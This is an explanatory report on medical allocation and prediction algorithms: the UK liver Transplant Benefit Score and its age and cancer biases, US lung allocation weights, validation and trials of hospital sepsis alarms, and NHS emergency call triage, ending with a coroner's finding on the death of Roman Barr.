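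Kyle Johnson, a lung patient and living donor, also disagreed with the board and asked OPTN to restore the old weights. An anonymous commenter welcomed action on out-of-sequence offers because such offers erode trust, but wanted OPTN to return waiting-list survival to 25 points and give past living donors more than 4.7 points for the risk they had taken. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, accepted the board's authority to decide but asked it to explain why it had departed from its experts' advice.

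Comments like these help find groups that a simulation has overlooked, but they are a poor way to choose the weights, because the people who write are mostly patients who know they stand to lose. Future patients who would benefit from faster placement cannot know it, and nobody campaigns for them.

In June, a board member asked for out-of-sequence figures by organ to judge the effect of the lung change, and HRSA's Sarah Laskey replied that this reporting was still in development (OPTN, 2026). The agenda for the board's August 20 meeting included a separate policy on out-of-sequence offers, due for public comment in September, but no vote on the lung weights (OPTN, 2026). The emergency change will expire in May 2027 unless the board acts.

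## The British liver score and its effect on younger patients

MELD, the American liver score, ranks patients by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant. The United Kingdom ranks most adult patients by how many extra days of life a particular donor liver would probably give them. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body responsible for organ donation, introduced this Transplant Benefit Score on March 20, 2018, as the core of a new National Liver Offering Scheme. Deaths on the waiting list fell over the next two years. But doctors and patients outside NHSBT found that the score disadvantaged young adults and people with liver cancer, and in 2025 a review recommended redesigning the scheme.

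### Why Britain chose benefit over need

Before 2018, each donor hospital was in one transplant centre's zone, and that centre's doctors chose the recipient. They chose mainly by how urgently their patients needed a liver, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. Doctors could judge urgency with UKELD, a British counterpart of MELD that uses a few blood tests. Patients competed only with others at the same centre, so their chance of a transplant depended partly on where they lived.

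In November 2013 NHSBT set up a working group to compare national allocation systems. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joins the list. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three candidates. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, though some of them won't live long after surgery. Ranking by utility favours whoever would live longest with the new liver, which tends to leave out the sickest. Ranking by benefit uses the difference between expected survival with the transplant and without it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in simulations the benefit rule reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life. The group recommended it in November 2014.

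The score applies only to livers from donors declared brain-dead, about half of the total. When a donor dies after the heart stops, the nearest transplant centre still gets the liver and picks the patient. People with sudden liver failure go ahead of everyone on the ordinary list. The computer also sets aside one liver in ten, at random, for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, that ruin a person's life without showing up as a high risk of death. Among these patients, the one who has waited longest comes first. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 livers that hospitals transplanted after an offer based on the score, in a period with about 6,600 liver transplants.

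As in the United States, surgeons can decline a liver for the patient at the top of the ranking, and they often do. The median donor liver went through two such offers, and one patient received 34. But doctors could not move a patient up the ranking, and patients had no right of appeal.

### Two predictions and a five-year limit

For each liver, the computer makes two predictions about every patient with a suitable blood group and a weight within 20 kg of the donor's. One model predicts how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and another predicts how long the patient would survive after receiving this liver. The Transplant Benefit Score is the second prediction minus the first, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

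NHSBT's policy lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient facts include age, five blood tests, kidney support, the type of liver disease, fluid in the abdomen, earlier abdominal surgery, a current hospital stay and the year of joining the list. For patients with liver cancer, the models also use the number and size of the tumours, a tumour marker in the blood and hepatitis C infection. The donor facts include age, cause of death, diabetes and how well the blood groups match. Statisticians fitted both models to records in the UK Transplant Registry.

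Both predictions stop at five years. A model estimates the patient's chance of being alive on each of the next 1,826 days, and adding up those chances gives an expected number of days alive, which can never exceed 1,826. (The British Liver Trust's explanation for patients describes the chance of being alive in five years, but the scores are in days.) In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues attribute the limit to the developers having only five years of follow-up data readily available.

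The limit can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the models could predict two invented patients' remaining years exactly:

| | 28-year-old | 62-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years left without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years left with a transplant | 33 | 16 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 15 |
| Years with a transplant, counted up to five | 5 | 5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 2 | 4 |

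Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains twice as many years as the older one, but only half as many before the cutoff, because 28 of the younger patient's 30 extra years fall after it.

A patient group warned of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In a submission quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, it said the limit understated the years a young person could gain. It also pointed out that children and very small adults had priority for small livers, while young adults had to compete with all other adults. The developers' 2024 paper discusses the five-year limit as a weakness of the score but, according to Narayanan and colleagues, leaves out its effect on younger patients.

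The limit also means that the second model gives almost everyone roughly the same figure, around 4.5 years, because about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant. Most of the difference between patients' scores therefore comes from the first model, which measures need. NHSBT had chosen the score over a simpler ranking by need because it also took survival after surgery into account, but in practice that part hardly affects the order.

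### Patients with cancer

In a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison pointed out that if two patients were alike in everything else, the model predicted that the one with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list. Longer predicted survival on the list lowers a patient's score, and for the first three years of the scheme patients with cancer rarely received livers through it.

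The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different groups of people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in ways that the inputs don't capture, which could explain the error. No coefficient in either model represents a survival benefit from cancer, so the error appears only when someone enters the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without. Narayanan and colleagues compare it to the error of an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did have better outcomes in the model's data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care.

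Other clinicians defended the score in letters to *The Lancet*, which a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises. Raj and colleagues replied that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant, because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, which the critics had proposed as an alternative, has its own difficulties with cancer. Their point is fair, since the American system needs exception points for these patients. Raj and colleagues give a plausible reason why cancer patients as a group might need a liver less urgently, but their reply is a weaker defence of a formula in which the same person's prospects improve if they develop a tumour.

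NHSBT updated the estimates behind the score on October 4, 2022, five months before the critics' letter appeared. In April 2025, patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

### The 2024 study of age

In 2024 the doctors behind the cancer letter, with several colleagues, published a modelling study of age. They began with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The team combined their blood tests and ages with synthetic data representing typical cases, calculated each person's score, and compared two age groups. These are the medians:

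| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UKELD (severity) | 56 | 56 |
| MELD 3.0 (severity) | 18 | 18 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the British and American measures, yet the older group's score was almost twice as high. Some older people could score high enough to probably get an offer while they were still too well to join the list (a UKELD below 49). Many younger people needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease, to reach the same score. The hepatologist Palak Trivedi had told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill. The study supports a weaker version of that claim.

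Almost all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. The groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant, but by only 26 days after one. The five-year limit explains why a young patient gets no credit for the decades after surgery, but the low score also depends on the model's assumption that age itself makes patients die much sooner, even when their blood test results are the same. The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make these predictions inaccurate. Their own patients came from a single unit, and the study calculated scores without following patients through actual liver offers.

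If the predictions are accurate, there is a good argument for the ranking. The typical older patient would die within nine months, while the younger one could wait more than two years and might get a later liver. Mortality also evened out across age groups after 2018, even as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, so by that measure the scheme removed an inequality.

But surviving the wait is a low standard for people in their twenties and thirties. The website agediscrimination.info reported in August 2023 that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes testimony from people who lost jobs and careers while waiting. One, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide in case life got any worse. The score counts days alive and takes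 no account of these harms. The 2024 study also concluded that deaths on the list were too narrow a measure of what a transplant achieves.

### The evidence in the score's favour

Allen and colleagues published the fullest defence of the score in 2024. They built the two models on registry data and tested them on a separate group of patients. The test simulated who would have received each liver under the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone, and the combined score. They compared the estimated deaths and years of life with what had actually happened, and the combined score performed best. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell (p<0.0001), patients survived longer from the day they joined the list (p=0.005), and survival after surgery did not get worse. NHSBT used the score to offer 68% of the livers from brain-dead donors in that period.

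NHSBT introduced the score in 2018 on the same day that it moved from regional to national sharing, so comparing results before and after can't separate the effects of the two changes. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from national sharing or from a more accurate measure of need. The simulation is better evidence of the score's own effect because it applied different rules to the same patients. But its results depend on estimates, since nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived under a different rule.

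The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme the figure has ranged from 6% to 12% depending on the period, according to NHSBT's review of its first ninety months, so in the worst period patients did no better than before. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and from March to July 2020 NHSBT suspended the ranking and let centres choose among their urgent patients. Survival one year after transplant has not changed significantly.

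The same review records that in September 2019 a software update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered the number of patients who appeared in the ranking. NHSBT removed the change after eight days.

### How a patient found out

Narayanan and colleagues retell the *Financial Times* investigation of November 2023, which centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She learned by accident that a score would decide whether she received a liver. Her own liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

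Then Meredith found an online calculator. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had co-written the cancer letter, had built it with his team. Anyone could enter a patient's details and see the score, and she saw from the results how heavily it was weighted against people her age. A patient can see the effect of age without understanding survival models, by changing only the age and keeping the blood tests the same.

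NHSBT described the score's inputs prominently in public. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people who study lists of inputs for unfairness are looking in the wrong place, because what a model predicts often matters more than what goes into it. The list shows that the score uses age, but not which age group benefits. A reader can work that out from the five-year limit, as the patient group did in 2015.

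### What the health service has changed

NHSBT updated the estimates in 2022 and made one other change on May 23, 2023, when it stopped counting a current hospital stay in the models for patients without cancer. Neither change affected the five-year limit. In early 2025 it began a full review and asked patients whether the scheme should continue. The seven patient organisations, whose statement gathered 103 signatures in a week, wanted independent experts to check the calculation. They also wanted NHSBT to reconsider the weight given to age and to make the score reflect quality of life.

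The draft report went further. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response of September 29, 2025, describes the draft's main recommendations. A need-based score that included quality of life would replace the present one, and age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal, and they and their doctors would have an official tool for calculating scores. Patients with cancer or variant syndromes would join the same ranking, with standard exception points. The draft also acknowledged that some agreed changes to the scheme had not been implemented after more than five years.

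PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and is usually diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. It welcomed the proposals but asked NHSBT to let individual centres keep allocating livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system had proved fair. Doctors had been using those livers to help patients left waiting under the national ranking.

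Ranking patients by need instead of benefit would bring Britain closer to the American approach. But if older patients die sooner than younger ones with the same UKELD score, removing age from the ranking will lead to more of them dying while waiting. Determining how many would require better waiting-list data than the 2024 study had.

NHSBT's policy of October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which includes age as an input. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the doctors who wrote the 2023 letter on cancer.

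## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

A sepsis alarm runs around the clock on the records of every patient in a ward or emergency department, unlike a transplant score, which runs when a donor organ becomes available. The alarm alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. The staff then decide what to do.

Sepsis affects 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from NHLBI, a US government research institute. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to government figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

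Sepsis treatment, which includes antibiotics, fluids and removing the source of infection, works better when it starts early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% relative rise in mortality. At that rate, a six-hour delay would raise a 10% risk of dying to nearly 13%. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses, and doctors often can't tell until later who had sepsis.

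### From the patient's record to the nurse

COMPOSER, a neural network used at two emergency departments in San Diego, is a good example of how such an alarm works. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*.

Once an hour the software collects the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic record and calculates a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the data differ too much from the training cases, perhaps because someone mistyped a value, the software labels the case "indeterminate", which reduces false alarms.

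The developers set the threshold to catch 80% of cases. In earlier tests, about 20% of the alarms at that setting were true. If a score exceeds the threshold, a message giving the main reasons for the score appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. No message appears if staff have already started the standard sepsis treatment.

The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are under way, or that a doctor will be told immediately. The first answer silences the alarm for that patient for 8 hours, even if the nurse is wrong, and the other two silence it for 12 hours.

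If the nurse calls a doctor, the doctor examines the patient and may decide that the patient doesn't have sepsis, or may order blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In the first five months, nurses notified a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed 5.9% of the messages without answering. The system produced about 235 alarms a month, fewer than two per nurse.

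Some hospitals use a much simpler rule called qSOFA, which needs no training data. It checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and raises an alarm if a patient has at least two of the three.

### The Michigan test of 2021

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model used a regression formula to combine weighted facts from the patient's record into a score, which it updated every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

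In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published one, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They went through 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and counted an alarm whenever the score reached 6, a value within Epic's recommended range. Their totals give this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
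| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alarm during 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alarms were true, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

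Doctors had given prompt antibiotics to most of the 843 patients whom the model caught. An alarm could have helped the other 183, about one patient for every 38 alarms. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) wrongly reported that the model found 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. The 183 are 7% of all the patients with sepsis, and the abstract doesn't give the number whom clinicians missed.

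Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration". Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should set a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases and would not have changed the AUC, so the objection does not undermine the main finding. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, which is a fair point in the model's favour.

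Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

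Epic's definition caused a deeper problem because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, which raises the score and triggers an alarm for something the doctor already suspects. A second Michigan study tested how much of the model's accuracy came from this. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole stay, 63% of the time before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% of the time before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance.

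### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model that addresses much of this criticism. It combines many small decision trees, and its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, the international clinical definition of sepsis. Each hospital can also retrain it on its own patients. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still had the old model.

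Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems that had retrained it. For comparison, they chose the threshold at each site that caught 60% of the cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
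| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old model, running silently at the same sites, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alarms were true. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy (AUC 0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it no longer depends on doctors noticing first.

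But a threshold of 14 at one hospital was equivalent to 37 at another, so a hospital can't copy its neighbour's setting. The last row of the table is also easy to overlook. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alarm.

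Sepsis-3 counts a case only if the patient had a blood culture and antibiotics, so these figures leave out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated for it. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and compared the same patients' scores against three definitions of sepsis. With Sepsis-3 there were 5,832 cases and the AUC was 0.89. With the definition that Medicare uses to grade hospitals there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94, and with the one that the government uses for surveillance there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85.

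Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled the outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients, and that the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range Epic had claimed. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a reasonable reply given Wong and colleagues' results, but more than 100 organisations were still running the old model in 2025.

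Duke University's model, Sepsis Watch, also ranked patients well outside the hospitals where it was developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, applied it to 205,005 past visits at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, but the share of alarms that were true, averaged over all thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25. Mass General Brigham's result on the same measure for Epic's version 2 was 0.24 under Sepsis-3. Sepsis is rare among emergency patients, so even a model that ranks patients very well raises mostly false alarms.

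Trained models seem to beat the simple criteria. Wong and colleagues rate version 2 above qSOFA and an older checklist called SIRS, though they took the results for those rules from published studies and did not run them on their own patients. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alarms they evaluated from TREWS, a trained model from Johns Hopkins University. Among patients flagged by rules similar to the one TREWS replaced, fewer than 20% had sepsis. The 38% leaves out alarms that nobody evaluated, so the real gap is probably smaller.

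### Whether alarms prevent deaths

An accurate alarm saves no lives if staff don't act on it or would have acted without it. To find out whether an alarm prevents deaths, researchers have to compare patients with and without it, and the reliability of the result depends on how they form the two groups.

The best-known favourable result comes from TREWS. Scientific American reported that it helped staff treat sepsis nearly two hours earlier on average and cut hospital deaths from sepsis by 18%. The study followed patients at five hospitals but did not assign them to groups at random. Boussina and colleagues write that the benefit appeared when a clinician had confirmed the alarm. But clinicians decide which alarms to confirm, and they may do so faster when the case is clear or the ward is quiet. Those patients might have done better anyway. The researchers adjusted for differences between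 patients, but only for those in the records.

The COMPOSER study (Boussina et al.) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the alarm went live in December 2022 with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A statistical model that accounted for season, age, severity and other factors predicted mortality of 11.4% without the alarm, so the reported fall was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved. More than half of that fall therefore depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible, since the alarm began in winter, when sepsis patients do worse.

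The alarm may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The study included only patients who had a blood culture and several days of antibiotics. An alarm that prompts more of both will add milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Sepsis patients did rise from about 7.2 to 7.9 per day, while deaths stayed at about 0.75 per day. But winter could also explain the rise, and patients were about equally ill on average in both periods, which is evidence against an increase in milder cases. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two departments.

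*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's model at one health system, has a similar design and a larger effect. It used 86,884 hospital stays from before staff could see the scores to predict outcomes in the next 14,254. Deaths among all inpatients came to 1.21%, one third below the predicted 1.82%, and antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. If about one third of the patients who die in hospital have sepsis, the alarm would have had to save nearly all of them to produce that fall. It may also have helped patients who were deteriorating for other reasons, but it probably didn't cause most of the difference.

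Random assignment avoids these problems because who gets the alarm depends only on chance. The largest randomised test, SCREEN, ran in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021 and used the simple qSOFA rule. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes how the alarm ran on all 45 wards from the start, but staff couldn't see it. Every two months it became visible on five more wards, in random order, until staff on all of them could see it. The nurse and the doctor both had to acknowledge each visible alarm.

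Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives the results for 60,055 patients. Among patients with visible alarms, 937 of 29,442 (3.2%) died in hospital, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) with hidden alarms. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alarms (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The raw death rates were similar because most patients with hidden alarms came early in the trial and most with visible alarms came later, when COVID-19 had filled the wards. Of the patients with visible alarms, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alarms, and more of them had weak immune systems.

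An adjustment was therefore necessary, but the whole benefit depends on getting it right. A 15% reduction means about 165 fewer deaths than expected. Of the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alarm, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% on the other wards, or about 330 more patients. The gap in lactate tests was smaller. It would be surprising if changes of this size saved 165 people, even allowing for more antibiotics and closer attention.

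The visible alarms were also associated with some harms. New infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads after antibiotic treatment, were more common (adjusted odds ratio 1.30), as were new dialysis (1.20) and emergency calls for cardiac arrest (1.24). Infections with drug-resistant bacteria were less common. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the journal *JAMA* for publishing the trial without discussing whether such a small effect matters to patients.

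Smaller randomised trials have also found benefits. Boussina and colleagues cite one with 142 intensive care patients in which a trained model reduced deaths, and another in which patients of a hospital using Epic's score spent more days alive and out of hospital. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alarm, compared with about 60% without it. There is fairly good evidence that alarms speed up treatment but weaker evidence that they prevent deaths, and no trial on the scale of SCREEN has tested a trained model.

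### Ignored alarms and patients who never trigger one

Every one of these systems leaves treatment to a person, so the alarms themselves decide very little. If nobody responds to an alarm, it has no effect on the patient, whereas an implanted defibrillator delivers its shock unless someone has switched it off.

Staff often don't respond to the alarms. According to Henry and colleagues, users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alarms, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them. At one health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alarms in 2023. People who receive many false alarms stop paying attention to the true ones, which researchers call *alarm fatigue*. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News, Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heartbeat. The sepsis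 warning came up two or three times a day, and each time the nurses worried that they were failing him.

Alarm fatigue depends on an alarm's design as well as its accuracy. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alarms, and in more than half of cases did so within an hour. At clinicians' request, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alarm. This made the alarms easier to check at the bedside but delayed some of them. In SCREEN, where acknowledgement was compulsory, nurses acknowledged 73% of the alarms.

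The opposite worry is that staff will trust the system too much. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS. The interviewees regarded it as a second pair of eyes and said they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with it. But several feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one had seen it happen. Some also feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care and require doctors to treat patients even when they disagreed with an alarm.

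Over-reliance is most dangerous for patients who never trigger an alarm. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the patient, but a missed case produces no message to overrule. In the Michigan test, the algorithm missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. If staff take the absence of an alarm to mean that a patient is safe, the algorithm has in effect decided that these patients can wait, and the hospital made part of that decision when it chose the threshold. SCREEN offers some reassurance, because it counted deaths among all ward patients, including those who triggered no alarm, and found no overall increase. The COMPOSER study counted only patients who had sepsis, so it did not measure the alarm's effect on everyone else.

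Hospitals have little outside help in finding such failures. MedCity News reported in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration had never reviewed many of the prediction models in use. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, no one is required to tell a central body when faulty AI leads to inadequate care. The Michigan researchers found the 1,709 missed patients only because they chose to check their own hospital's records.

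## Triage of emergency calls, emergency patients and ventilators

Triage means sorting people by urgency when staff can't help everyone at once. A triage result stands until someone changes it, unlike a sepsis alarm. The people ranked last have to wait. In England, a computer script largely determines how fast an ambulance comes. Emergency departments sort patients again when they arrive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American states had rules for choosing who would get a ventilator if there were too few.

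### From a 999 call to an ambulance category

Call handlers in more than half of the systems that answer 999, England's emergency number, work through a script called NHS Pathways. They are trained to use it but have no clinical qualification. Handlers on the non-emergency line, 111, also use it. NHS England (2026), which is responsible for the script, reports that it supports over 2.5 million assessments a month.

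According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, the call handler first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and about conditions that callers often name correctly, such as a heart attack or stroke. If an answer is serious enough, an ambulance sets off and the questions stop. Otherwise the handler picks the part of the body with the worst symptom, and each answer determines the next question. The questions move from dangerous causes to milder ones, so a long call usually means a less urgent problem. The script leads to an outcome such as an ambulance, an appointment or advice on self-care, not a diagnosis. Handlers must pass complex or unclear cases to a clinician, who can change the outcome.

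Ambulance calls fall into four categories. The table compares the standards in NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2026) with the response times for July 2026 in NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). Nine out of ten patients get a response within the 90th-centile time.

| Category | Standard: average | Standard: 90th centile | July 2026: average | July 2026: 90th centile |
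| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, life-threatening | 7 min | 15 min | 8 min | 14 min |
| 2, emergency | 18 min | 40 min | 30 min | 1 h 1 min |
| 3, urgent | none | 2 h | 1 h 51 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 4, less urgent | none | 3 h | 2 h 25 min | 5 h 37 min |

A patient in Category 2 therefore waited about 22 minutes longer on average than one in Category 1.

### What call triage misses

A cautious script sends ambulances to people who don't need them, which leaves fewer for those who do. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) measured unnecessary dispatches and missed emergencies among 12,653 adults in Yorkshire who called 999 with suspected COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. Handlers there used a script called the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System. They sent an ambulance to 84% of callers, including 95%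 of those who died or needed organ support within 30 days. But about 4,230 of the roughly 10,650 ambulances went to people who neither went to hospital nor deteriorated in this way. Of the 2,000 callers who got no ambulance, 70 (3.5%) died or needed organ support. The median age of those 70 was about 62, compared with 80 for callers who died or needed organ support after being sent an ambulance.

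On the 111 line, a clinician, usually a nurse, calls back about half of all callers after a call handler has assessed them using the script. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two assessments for 98,946 calls in north-west England. Among patients who went to an emergency department within 24 hours, the handlers had rated 93.5% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians 80.4%. The clinicians raised far fewer false alarms. Of the patients they rated as needing care within two hours, 46% went to an emergency department, compared with 21% for the handlers. This comparison favours the clinicians somewhat, since patients heard their advice last and may have acted on it.

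The clinicians' overrides corrected many of the script's mistakes but added others, because their caution about false alarms led them to underrate more of the urgent patients. Hospital staff judged 3,003 of the patients to need immediate or very urgent care. The handlers had put 53% of them in the one-hour group or higher, and the clinicians only 23%. The risk of underrating an urgent patient varied far more between clinicians than between patients with different symptoms.

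The study left out callers whom the script had sent straight to emergency care or told to look after themselves, so its results can't include the script's worst misses. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11% of patients given self-care advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and 88% of those had urgent needs.

Ambulance services can also move the threshold when demand surges. A planning document in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes several pandemic levels. Some callers who would get a low-priority response at the first level would, at the third, get advice on managing at home. Anyone fighting for breath would stay in Category 2 at every level. The planners wanted all ambulance services to switch levels together, after a national decision.

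### The death of Roman Barr

When Roman Barr, aged 22, had an asthma attack on December 14, 2023, the ambulance service put his family's calls in Category 2. The coroner concluded in *Roman Barr* (Lee, 2026) that the script's wording had probably kept him out of Category 1. The handler asked whether he was "a deathly colour", and his father did not understand the question. Barr was of mixed ethnicity, and his father had explained that his son had darker skin. Barr's lips were bluish, but the handler didn't ask about them.

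The service twice told the family that no ambulance would be free for several hours, because crews were waiting at hospitals to hand over patients. His parents drove him instead, and his heart stopped on the way. Lee found that even that day, a Category 1 ambulance would have been expected within about ten minutes, and that earlier treatment by a crew would probably have saved him.

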